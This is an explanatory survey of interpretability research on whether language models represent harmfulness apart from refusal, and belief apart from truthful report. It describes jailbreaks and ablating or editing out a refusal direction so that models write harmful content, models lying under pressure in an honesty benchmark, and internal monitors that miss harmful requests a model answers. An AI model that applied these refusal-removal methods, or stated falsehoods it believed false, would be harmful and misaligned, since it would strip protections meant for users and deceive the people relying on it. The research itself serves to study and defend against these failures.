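# Do language models encode judgment apart from output? Harmfulness and refusal, belief and truthful report

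## What would show that a model's judgment is separate from what it says?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model produces its output through a long computation, and anyone with access to the model's internals can record every number in it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent and how they produce the output. One of its questions, prominent since 2025, is whether a model can register something about its input, such as that a request is dangerous or a statement is false, and still produce output that goes against it.

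A user can sometimes get bomb-making instructions from an assistant by disguising the request, which is called a jailbreak. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found that a model's internal activity on some disguised requests still looked like its activity on plainly harmful ones. In those cases, some part of the model had registered the harm even though the model helped, so the disguise had not simply made the request seem harmless.

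The other case concerns facts. When asked neutrally, a model gives the 2020 US poverty rate as 11.4%, which is correct. When asked to draft a press statement for a client who would prefer a different figure, it writes that figure instead. Did the model still represent the correct figure internally when it wrote the wrong one, or did the client's preference change what it represented as true?

Both cases suggest that a model first forms an assessment, which a later step then turns into words or fails to. For refusal, researchers have found a single direction in the model's internal space whose removal sharply reduces refusals. It is much less clear whether truthful statements depend on a comparable reporting stage. The appeal of this two-step account is a reason to state in advance what evidence would count against it.

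### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability as the next word and "banana" a low one. The model computes that prediction from the last token's vector alone, so any relevant information from "New" and "Orleans" must reach that vector first.

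Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on each token separately. The attention module has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens to draw on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes the vector at each token as a shared channel that each layer reads and adds its results to.

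vector after a layer = vector before it + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

The residual stream is a running vector. Every component only adds to it, so a researcher can work out what one attention head contributed and remove that contribution alone. The values in the stream on a particular run are the model's activations.

The token position a direction is taken from matters, as well as the layer. Chat models place a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark the end of the turn, so the request ends before the whole prompt does. The harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, comes from the last token of the request. The refusal direction, which raises or lowers the model's tendency to refuse, usually comes from the end of the prompt.

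### Directions and probes

A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and a property such as harmfulness rarely corresponds to a single one. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a line through the space along which the property increases or decreases. The most common method, difference of means, is to run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, average each group's activations at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other.

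In a two-dimensional example, harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), and scaling it to length one gives the unit vector v = (1, 0). The dot product h·v measures how far an activation h lies along v. For h = (3, 4) it is 3, halfway between the two groups' averages along v. This method doesn't guarantee that v represents harm. If the harmful requests were longer, or if the model refused all of them and none of the harmless ones, v would also reflect length or refusal.

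A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activation coordinates. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item from one class scores higher than a randomly chosen item from the other. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every pair backwards, so it is still picking up a signal. This can happen when a prompt tells the model to lie and the probe has tracked the coming answer instead of the truth.

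### Steering, ablation and patching

Probes only observe a model's activations. To test whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers alter them partway through a run and let the computation continue.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength. With v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the activation (3, 4) becomes (5, 4). A request whose activation was between the harmful and harmless groups is now where harmful requests are along v.

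Ablation removes a direction. For a unit vector v,

h' = h − (h·v)v

so that h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0) give (3, 4) − 3·(1, 0) = (0, 4). The other coordinate survives untouched. Notice that the result lies at 0 along v, while the harmless requests in the example average 1. An ablated activation need not resemble anything that ordinary text would produce, which is one reason to check that the model still writes sensibly afterwards. Researchers also use "ablation" for switching off a whole component, such as an attention head.

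Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, if a model answers a question correctly under an honest prompt and falsely under a lying prompt, researchers can copy the output of one attention head from the honest run into the lying run. They then compare the model's score for the true answer with its score for the false one. If the difference is +2 in the honest run, −2 in the lying run and +1 after the patch, the patch recovers three quarters of the gap, and that head accounts for much of the difference between the two runs.

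### A working sense of "belief"

To say that a model lied, we need a belief that its statement contradicts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines belief in a way that leaves open whether models have minds. Under this definition, a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer.

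The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer. The model receives a pressure prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, and separately answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions. A second language model records which answer each response commits to. If the neutral answers agree, they are treated as the model's belief. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure differs from that belief, and as inaccurate if the belief differs from the facts. Evasive replies do not count as lies, nor do cases where the neutral answers disagree.

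Measuring honesty separately from accuracy mattered because, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so their rates of lying, 27% to 63% for ten of the best known, are a poor guide to current systems. The automatic verdicts matched hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples, which leaves roughly one verdict in seven open to doubt.

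Ren and colleagues define lying to include an intent to make someone accept the falsehood, although they build that intent into their scenarios and do not measure it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, requires only that the model state something false while believing it false. This looser definition suits laboratory experiments better, because many of them use instructed lying, in which the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly and nobody is deceived. A truthful report is a statement that agrees with the model's belief, whether or not the belief is correct.

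Cooney and colleagues also point to a difficulty that neutral questions do not solve. Developers can train a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it may instead have come to believe the claim or learned a reflex with no belief behind it. Telling these cases apart is itself a form of lie detection, so the argument risks being circular. An experimenter can remove a prompt that causes a falsehood and ask again, but when training causes it, there is no obvious neutral condition to return to.

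One approach is to look for the belief inside the model, using a probe we have some reason to trust. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating an internal representation as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. Few probes have met all four conditions, and researchers disagree about how close truth probes come.

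### Four tests

The claim that judgment and statement are separate breaks up into four findings that an experiment could make or fail to make.

1. A probe can read the judgment from the activations even when the output departs from it.
2. Changing the judgment changes the output, and also changes the model's answers to direct questions about the judgment.
3. Changing the output step leaves the judgment intact.
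4. Random or unrelated interventions do not have the same effects.

Reading a judgment is the easiest of these and proves the least. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows why with a tiny network that takes three numbers, say 2, 3 and 4, and computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two (5), the sum of all three (9) and the last number alone (4). Its output uses only the 9. A probe on the first intermediate value will read "2 + 3" perfectly, yet the network would still output 9 if that 5 were overwritten with any other number. A probe can therefore find information that the network doesn't use.

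A large model can encode a lot of information it doesn't use, and a probe can also succeed by reading the wrong thing. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a truth probe that scored above 80% on common facts but had been trained on statements without negations. When the data included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probe was not detecting truth in general. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. This can reveal that a probe is flexible enough to fit noise, but not whether the model uses what the probe reads.

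In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode from a model's activations and what affects the model's answers. They prompted Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, they ranked the features by how strongly a truth probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, although it shifted the probe's reading about five times as much. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap, in which information about the state of a task could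 be recovered from the activations but did not always guide what the agent did.

Intervening on the judgment is a stronger test, but only if the experimenter checks more than the output. If steering along a proposed harmfulness direction makes a model refuse to explain how to bake a cake, the steering may have changed the model's assessment of the request or triggered refusal directly. The refusal alone doesn't show which happened, so Zhao and colleagues also asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets a matching condition, called grounding, for reports about internal states, which is that changing the state must change the report.

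The Gemma experiment shows why such a check is needed. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features switched 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way. The intervention pushed answers towards "false" whether or not the statements were true. It did not make the model more accurate, so the result is no evidence that it revealed a suppressed belief.

To show that the output step is separate, an intervention has to change what the model says without changing what it has worked out. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested this in a small experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model. The text gave an object a colour and a rule that sent blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. The researchers trained a subspace, a set of a few directions in the model's activations, so that swapping its contents between two runs would change the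 colour the model reported. The swap changed the reported colour every time and never changed the person chosen by the rule. A subspace trained on the choice of person changed that choice every time, but it also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The reported colour could therefore be changed without affecting the colour the model reasoned with, though the separation was only partial in the other direction.

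The result was less clear in other models. In Falcon3-3B, the intervention on the reported colour also changed the choice of person about half the time, and a third model could not apply the rule at all. Each figure comes from a single training run. The colour task involves no lying, so it shows what a separation would look like but not whether one exists for honesty.

A finding that the judgment "stayed intact" also needs care, because the measure may have been too insensitive to detect a change. Similarly, Barez and colleagues warn that if ablating a piece of information changes nothing, the model may still use that information through another pathway. An experiment that passes this test convincingly will also show that the same measure of judgment changes when something acts on the judgment itself.

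The strength of this evidence depends on its controls, because any change to a model's activations can change its output. The standard control is a random direction of the same length, which in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction under study. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random directions produced no clear systematic change in how often a model declined to answer, while the direction under study did. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), however, one random direction moved the measured outcome by 7 to 8 percentage points at the stronger settings, compared with no steering. The direction under study still moved it by 18 to 34 points relative to that random direction.

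Steele and colleagues built a difference-of-means direction to switch the model between an object's colour in reality and its colour in a painting or a dream. Steering along it flipped 48% of answers, but twenty random directions of the same size flipped between 16% and 58%, with an average of 40%, so the built direction did no better than chance. Three single random draws at one layer had flipped between 2% and 57%. Compared with only the weakest of these, the 48% would have looked like a real effect.

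## How was the judgment of harm told apart from the decision to refuse?

The experiments on refusal build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing a single direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals. That direction could mark a request as harmful, with refusal following from that, or it could trigger the refusal itself while the assessment of harm is encoded elsewhere in the activations.

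### One direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing each model's activations on harmful instructions from public safety benchmarks with its activations on everyday instructions. They compared activations only at the template tokens that follow the user's message. Among the many candidates that otherwise changed the model's behaviour little, they chose the one with the strongest effect on refusal.

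The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often wrote the harmful content. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". They judged harm separately with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, because a reply without an apology can still be garbled or useless. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

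Removal had little effect on other abilities. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on three general tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. The fourth test, TruthfulQA, was the only one about truthfulness. It tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and scores fell slightly in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

These results don't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. The models refused nearly every harmful instruction and almost none of the harmless ones, so the direction could track either. Choosing the candidate direction with the strongest effect on refusal doesn't help, since a direction that represented harm would also cause refusals when added. In one published reply, Gemma 7B with the direction added declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The steering may have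 made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have forced a refusal, after which the model produced the kind of reason that usually follows one. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers often assumed the refusal direction represented harm and used closeness to it as a measure of how harmful a request was.

A 2024 result suggested that a model might still recognize harmful requests without its refusal direction, which supposedly represented harm. Arditi and colleagues removed this direction from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and tested it on 159 harmful requests, with and without Llama 2's default system prompt. This prompt is a text placed before the conversation that tells the model to avoid harmful content. The edited model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests without the prompt and 4.4% with it. Arditi and colleagues speculate that the edit disabled the model's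 built-in refusal but left its ability to follow instructions. If so, the edited model could still tell which requests the instruction covered. However, the comparison includes only harmful requests, so it can't rule out that the system prompt made the model more likely to refuse any request.

### Two places to look

Zhao and colleagues first noticed that when they left out the fixed template tokens after the user's request, models refused harmful requests much less often. These tokens add no information about the request, and the model has already processed the whole request by its last token. Refusal therefore seemed to form, at least in some cases, after the model had everything it needed to assess the request.

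The researchers therefore compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. They did this in three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.

The researchers sorted plainly worded requests, with no jailbreak attached, into four groups: harmful requests the model refused, harmless requests it accepted, harmful requests it accepted, and harmless requests it refused. In the first two groups, the model behaves as its developers intended, but harm and refusal always occur together, so these groups alone can't separate them. The last two groups make it possible to tell them apart. An accepted harmful request shares its harmfulness with the first group and its outcome with the second, so the group it resembles shows whether the activations at that position mainly reflect harmfulness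 or refusal.

The measurement is simple. At a given layer and position, the researchers averaged the activations of the refused harmful requests into one centre, c₁, and those of the accepted harmless requests into another, c₂. For a misfit with activation h, one version of the score is

s = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If an accepted harmful request has a similarity of 0.8 to the first centre and 0.6 to the second, its score is +0.2 and it lies closer to the refused harmful group. A negative score would place it with the accepted harmless one.

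The misfits changed sides between the two positions:

| Kind of request | Closer group at the last token of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, the activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. At the end of the full prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. On plain requests, the models therefore pass the first of the four tests, which is whether a judgment can be recovered from the activations even when the output departs from it.

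Zhao and colleagues concede a second explanation for what happens at the end of the prompt. The activations there may still group by harmfulness, and the model may have misjudged the requests that fall in the wrong cluster. It would accept a harmful request because, by the end of the prompt, it has come to treat the request as harmless. On that reading there is only one judgment, which changes within a few template tokens. Distances between clusters can't rule this out, so the authors rely on steering to do so.

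They also checked whether the last token of the request was special by repeating the measurement in each model at every template token and at three tokens before them. The last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of misfit fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model. This makes a lucky choice of position less likely, but it also shows that the effect is narrow, because the pattern did not hold across all the models even one token earlier or later.

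A signal that appears at exactly one token could depend on what that token is. If the harmful requests in a dataset tend to end in a bare word and the harmless ones in a full stop, a direction built at that position will partly track punctuation. Matching how the requests end would help control for this in a repeat of the cluster analysis. The steering experiments also provide a check, because a direction that tracked only punctuation should not change a model's answer to a question about harm.

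### What jailbreaks do to the two readings

Zhao and colleagues gave every prompt two scores, one for harmfulness at the end of the request and one for refusal at the end of the prompt. They call these scores the model's beliefs. This is a looser use of the word than in the work on honesty, since a score shows only which of two groups an activation is closer to.

The harmfulness and refusal scores did not always move together. A model could refuse a request that scored as harmless or accept one that scored as harmful. The researchers also tested jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes (optimised text added to the end of a request), persuasive arguments for why the model should help, or templates that wrap the request in another task. For jailbreak prompts as a whole, the refusal score was negative, meaning that activations at the end of the prompt resembled those of accepted requests. The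 harmfulness score remained high for some kinds of jailbreak, which seem to have suppressed refusal while leaving the model's internal representation of harm mostly intact.

It is less certain how much of the harm reading survived jailbreaks, and the paper's wording on this has changed. In the July 2025 abstract, Zhao and colleagues wrote that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without "reversing" the internal belief of harmfulness. In the abstract for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, they replaced "reversing" with "suppressing". If a request has a harm score of +0.3 when asked plainly and +0.1 inside a jailbreak, the jailbreak has suppressed the score without reversing it, because the score is still positive. A score that records which group a request is nearer to supports the earlier wording better.

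Some jailbreaks also suppress the model's internal harm signal. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, finds that the two are separate in five model families and describes successful jailbreaks that suppress one or the other. So a successful jailbreak doesn't show that the model registered the harm and helped anyway, unless the harm signal is measured for that particular prompt.

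### Asking the model whether the request could cause harm

When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless requests, all three models began to refuse them. Adding the refusal direction had the same effect. Refusal alone therefore can't show whether a direction represents a judgment of harm or the decision to refuse, because adding either would make a model refuse.

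In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of roughly 84 degrees. Deleting the refusal direction should therefore remove only about 1% (0.1²) of the harmfulness direction's squared length. The overlap is still larger than chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the smallest Llama 2 model, typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in absolute value. Nearly perpendicular directions can also affect each other through the later layers, which combine them in ways that the angle doesn't capture.

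To separate the two accounts, the researchers devised the reply inversion task, in which the accounts predict different outputs. The prompt describes something a user wants, such as to make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

The choice of words is the point of the design. Chat models tend to open a helpful answer with something like "Certainly", and "No" belongs to the vocabulary of refusal. Here the usual pairing is inverted. A harmful request calls for the accepting word and a harmless request for the refusing one. (In one sentence of their LessWrong post, which their project page repeats, Zhao and colleagues give this mapping backwards. Their figure caption has it the right way round.)

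If the harmfulness direction represents harm, adding it to the cake prompt should make the model treat cake as dangerous and answer "Certainly". If it is a second refusal trigger, the model should still answer "No". Adding the refusal direction should produce "No" regardless of the request if that direction only triggers refusing words, but "Certainly" if it represents harm.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with one harmless and one harmful request:

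| What the user wants | Answer without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The result for the harmfulness direction is the strongest evidence in the paper. The same vector made the model refuse direct requests and say "Certainly" when asked whether a request was harmful. A change in how the model assesses the request accounts for both effects, whereas a direction that pushed it only towards refusing words or only towards agreeable words could not produce both. The result also satisfies the second test, since altering the judgment changed both the model's behaviour and its answer to a direct question about the judgment. Punctuation at the end of the request would explain this pattern poorly.

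The unchanged "No" on harmless requests is weak evidence that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment where it was, though Zhao and colleagues read it that way. The model already answered "No" to the cake prompt, and the direction favours words of refusal, so the answer could not have changed even if the judgment had. The answer to the bomb prompt could change, and adding the direction turned a correct "Certainly" into "No", so the model denied that making a bomb could cause harm.

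That answer counts against the old view that the refusal direction means "harmful", because adding it to the bomb prompt should then have strengthened the "Certainly". The authors conclude that the direction sets off refusing words directly, which explains both rows of the table. But if the direction can determine the answer on its own, the answer no longer reveals the model's judgment while the direction is active. The third test requires that changing the output step leave the judgment intact, and the inversion task can't measure this with the refusal direction switched on. A better check would be a reading taken from the activations at the end of the request during the same run, as long as the steering doesn't also act on that token.

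In the fourth test, which concerns controls, the two directions serve as a partial control for each other, because both caused refusals on direct requests but they had different effects on the question about harm. A strong disturbance of the activations would not by itself produce that difference. Comparing the two directions doesn't show how often a random direction of the same size would change the answer, and a later replication suggests that this matters. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B by adding a harm direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial 23% fell to none under steering of matched size with a random-direction control.

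### Is "No" a refusal?

When the authors described the work on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI safety, a commenter called jamies questioned how they measured refusal. In the experiments with ordinary requests, the refusal rate is the share of replies that contain stock phrases such as "Sorry". In the inversion task, it seemed to be the share of "No" answers. But a model that says "No, this could not cause harm" has answered the question rather than refused it. If steering along the refusal direction mostly produces such answers, jamies argued, then it has failed to produce real refusals, and the claim that the direction mediates refusal looks weaker. The commenter did not think this undermined the main purpose of the task, which was to show that the harmfulness direction elicits "Certainly" and the refusal direction does not.

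Jiachen Zhao, the lead author, confirmed that the refusal rate in the inversion task is the rate of "No" answers. The prompt allows only two words because the researchers wanted a setting where the two directions would lead to opposite results. Zhao said that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for a direction that makes the model produce refusing words. The kind of refusal it causes may be shallower than declining to answer. Zhao hypothesizes that the model learns during fine-tuning to use certain tokens to refuse, and that the direction mostly encodes the signal for those tokens. Zhao expected that without the two prescribed words, the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like "No".

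The reply implies that the refusal direction is closer to a switch for a family of phrases than to a representation of a decision, so "the decision to refuse" may overstate what it represents. This helps the case that judgment and refusal are separate, since a phrase switch does not assess harm. But it makes the inversion task harder to interpret, because the correct verdict on a harmless request, such as one about a cake, is also a word typical of refusals. Neutral answers would remove this overlap, for example "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, with the letters swapped on half the trials. A direction that only favours words of refusal should then have little effect on the verdict, while one that represents harm should change it whichever letter stands for harm.

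Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent across them. This is another reason to think that the two directions have different functions, and it fits a model that represents different harms differently but refuses them all in much the same way. It also means that a single harmfulness direction is an average over several, so it may work well for one kind of harm and poorly for another.

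### Latent Guard and the fine-tuning test

If a model still represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, its operator can use that representation to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard that does this. It compares the activation at a request's last token with activations from groups of harmful and harmless requests, and classifies the request by the nearer group. It needs no second model, because the protected model has already computed the activation.

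Latent Guard performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated classifier from Meta, on prompts that had jailbroken the models, harmful requests the models had accepted, and harmless requests they had refused. The widest reported gap was on persuasion prompts for Qwen2, where Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

Every persuasion prompt in that comparison contains a harmful request, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had refused, which such a detector would have misclassified. It flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts and classified the other quarter as harmless. That quarter doesn't fit the account in which a model recognizes the harm but fails to refuse, and persuasion seems to have changed the model's assessment as well as its response.

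Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rebuilt Latent Guard on a larger and newer model, Gemma-4-31B, and set it to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. Among indirectly worded harmful requests, Latent Guard flagged 66% of those the model refused but only 24% of those it answered. Llama Guard 3 caught only 4% of the answered requests, but 24% is still poor for a detector meant to catch harmful requests the model doesn't refuse.

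The fine-tuning experiment bears most directly on the third test. Zhao and colleagues trained models on examples of compliance until they accepted harmful instructions, but the harm reading remained largely unchanged. (The LessWrong post says the retrained models view harmful instructions as "harmless", evidently a slip, since the paper's abstract and the project page both say the opposite.) The experimenters changed the output but measured the judgment from the activations at the end of the request. So, unlike in the inversion task, the measurement doesn't depend on a word that the intervention might itself have forced.

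There is also some evidence that the reading would have changed if the judgment had. Karne found that wording the same request more softly lowered a harm reading of the same type in Gemma. The fine-tuning result does not show that the retrained models used the reading for anything.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may act mainly on representations of refusal that are shared across many topics. This might explain why a model trained to accept unsafe content in one area sometimes begins to misbehave in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They leave testing this idea to later work.

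Their project page, unlike the abstract, reports that the adversarial training had little effect on the models' internal readings of refusal as well as of harm. If that is right, the retrained models complied even though their activations at the end of the prompt still resembled those for requests they used to refuse. The training must then have changed something between the refusal signal and the first words of the reply, so the refusal direction would not be the last step before the output.

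## Does refusal depend on the judgment of harm, and in every model?

Zhao and colleagues found that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still accept it. Even so, refusal may depend on that representation most of the time. Chat models refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, so something that usually accompanies harm must trigger refusal. The trigger could be the representation of harm, a broader representation of right and wrong, or only wording common in dangerous requests.

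### Removing the harm direction

The most direct test is to remove a harm direction and count the refusals that remain. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, ran this test on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, using 200 jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse. At each layer they found the direction that best separated harmful prompts from safe ones. They then removed it at the one layer where a harmful prompt's value along that direction rises most steeply, usually between the 14th and the 18th.

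| Where they removed the direction | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer of steepest climb | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Removing the "harm" direction in the middle of the network eliminated more than a third of the refusals, while removing it near the start or the end reduced refusal by only 2.5 to 6.5 points. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on something along this direction. But Mohammad and Bayazıt don't report removing a random direction at the same middle layer, so the effect could come from disturbing the model at a sensitive depth. They also read the direction at the last token of the prompt. If that token belongs to the chat template, the "harm" direction may contain some of the refusal signal, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations there group by refusal.

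A different type of evidence also suggests that refusal depends on the judgment of harm. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds separate features for harmful content and for refusal. In Gemma and Llama models, suppressing the harm features affects refusal features further downstream.

### What pretraining builds and what post-training adds

Reblitz-Richardson asked more specifically how much of what a model represents about right and wrong influences refusal. The main model studied was OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes snapshots from throughout its training, so researchers can see when a representation appears.

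The study compared activations on moral and neutral texts from three datasets of everyday stories, fables and short statements about conduct. Each comparison gave one direction, and together the three span what the study calls the moral subspace. The subspace formed during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. At step 1,000, its cosine similarity with the final pretrained version was already 0.869, and it reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, rotated the subspace once by about 40 degrees and did not change it further.

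The refusal direction developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction in the pretrained model from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and compared it with the refusal direction after post-training. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, while unrelated directions in this space would typically give 0.012. A stricter comparison, using random directions with the same spread as the model's activations, gave up to 0.070. So the pretrained model had a weak precursor of the refusal direction, and post-training built most of the rest.

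Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 overstates the contrast with the moral subspace, because the first was measured between two points in pretraining and the second between the model before and after post-training. The moral subspace's cosine across post-training is 0.757, which is still far above 0.155.

A new direction doesn't have to mean a new behaviour, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that pretrained models already refuse fairly often, and that refusal directions taken from instruction-tuned models also work in them. On that account, post-training strengthens a mechanism that began to form in pretraining. The low cosine in OLMo-3 shows that the direction changed a lot, but the pretrained model may still have had another way of refusing.

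### The rank sweep

A model could have a rich moral representation but refuse based on only a small part of it. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of similar requests with opposite outcomes. In one pair in this style, the first request asks for help planning how to embezzle an employer's funds, and the second asks for help planning how to handle them honestly and keep clean records. The experiment patches activations from one request into the run on the other, then measures how far the model's state near the end of the prompt moves along two directions. One is the refusal direction, and the other is a moral judgment direction that separates states that precede approval from states that precede disapproval.

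The important step is to restrict the patch. Instead of copying everything that differs between the two requests, it copies only the part that lies within the first k directions of a moral subspace, and k grows from 1 to 16. For each of the two readings,

transfer at k = shift from the restricted patch / shift from the full patch

In the first 23 pairs, the full patch shifted the refusal reading by −0.0833. A patch restricted to the three moral directions described above shifted it by −0.0282, about 34% of the full patch's effect. A random patch of the same size shifted it by −0.0005.

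If refusal depended on the model's whole moral representation, the two transfers should rise together as the patch widens. In OLMo-3 they separated:

| Moral directions in the patch | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

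Patching more directions from the moral subspace kept changing the model's judgment, but had no further effect on refusal after the first three. Patching a single harm direction alone gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, about as much as patching the whole subspace. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal, and that most of what the model represents about right and wrong does not affect it.

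This supports only a partial dependence on harm. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect on refusal, the other two thirds comes from something else that differs between the paired requests. About 76% of the effect lies outside the 16 moral directions. Some of that may be harm that a single direction fails to capture, and some may come from differences in wording, since even closely matched requests differ in some words.

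The statistical evidence is also weak. The results pool the original 23 pairs with 19 new ones, the only ones that passed screening out of 48 written. On the new pairs alone, the interval for the refusal transfer touches zero. The judgment figures come from one set of pairs shared by all the runs, so the replication repeated only the refusal half of the comparison. There is no confidence interval for the gap at each value of k. The closest available figure is a difference of 0.21 between the two transfers, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson had predicted this before running the test and estimates that about 140 pairs would settle the question.

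The argument for a real gap therefore depends on the shape of the refusal curve. At 16 directions, the upper end of its interval is 0.41, well below the 0.66 for judgment. This is reasonable evidence, although the comparison ignores the error in the judgment figure.

Another limitation is that the sweep measures movement along a direction, not whether the model refuses. OLMo-3 is a poor model for testing refusal, because in a graded series of requests it refused only about 17% of those with the most harmful intent.

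### Removing refusal and testing moral judgment

The rank sweep changes the input to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson also did the reverse, editing the refusal direction out of the model's weights and checking whether the model could still judge right from wrong in 48 scenarios, each with a forced choice between two answers. This is a version of the third test, in which changing the output step should leave the judgment intact.

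| Model | Refusal rate, before and after | Moral-judgment accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5%, then 0% | 0.75, then 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%, then 0% | 0.875, then 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90%, then 47.5% | 0.75, then 0.604 |

OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 behave as the two-step account predicts. The edit eliminates refusal, and it changes judgment no more than removing random directions of the same size does.

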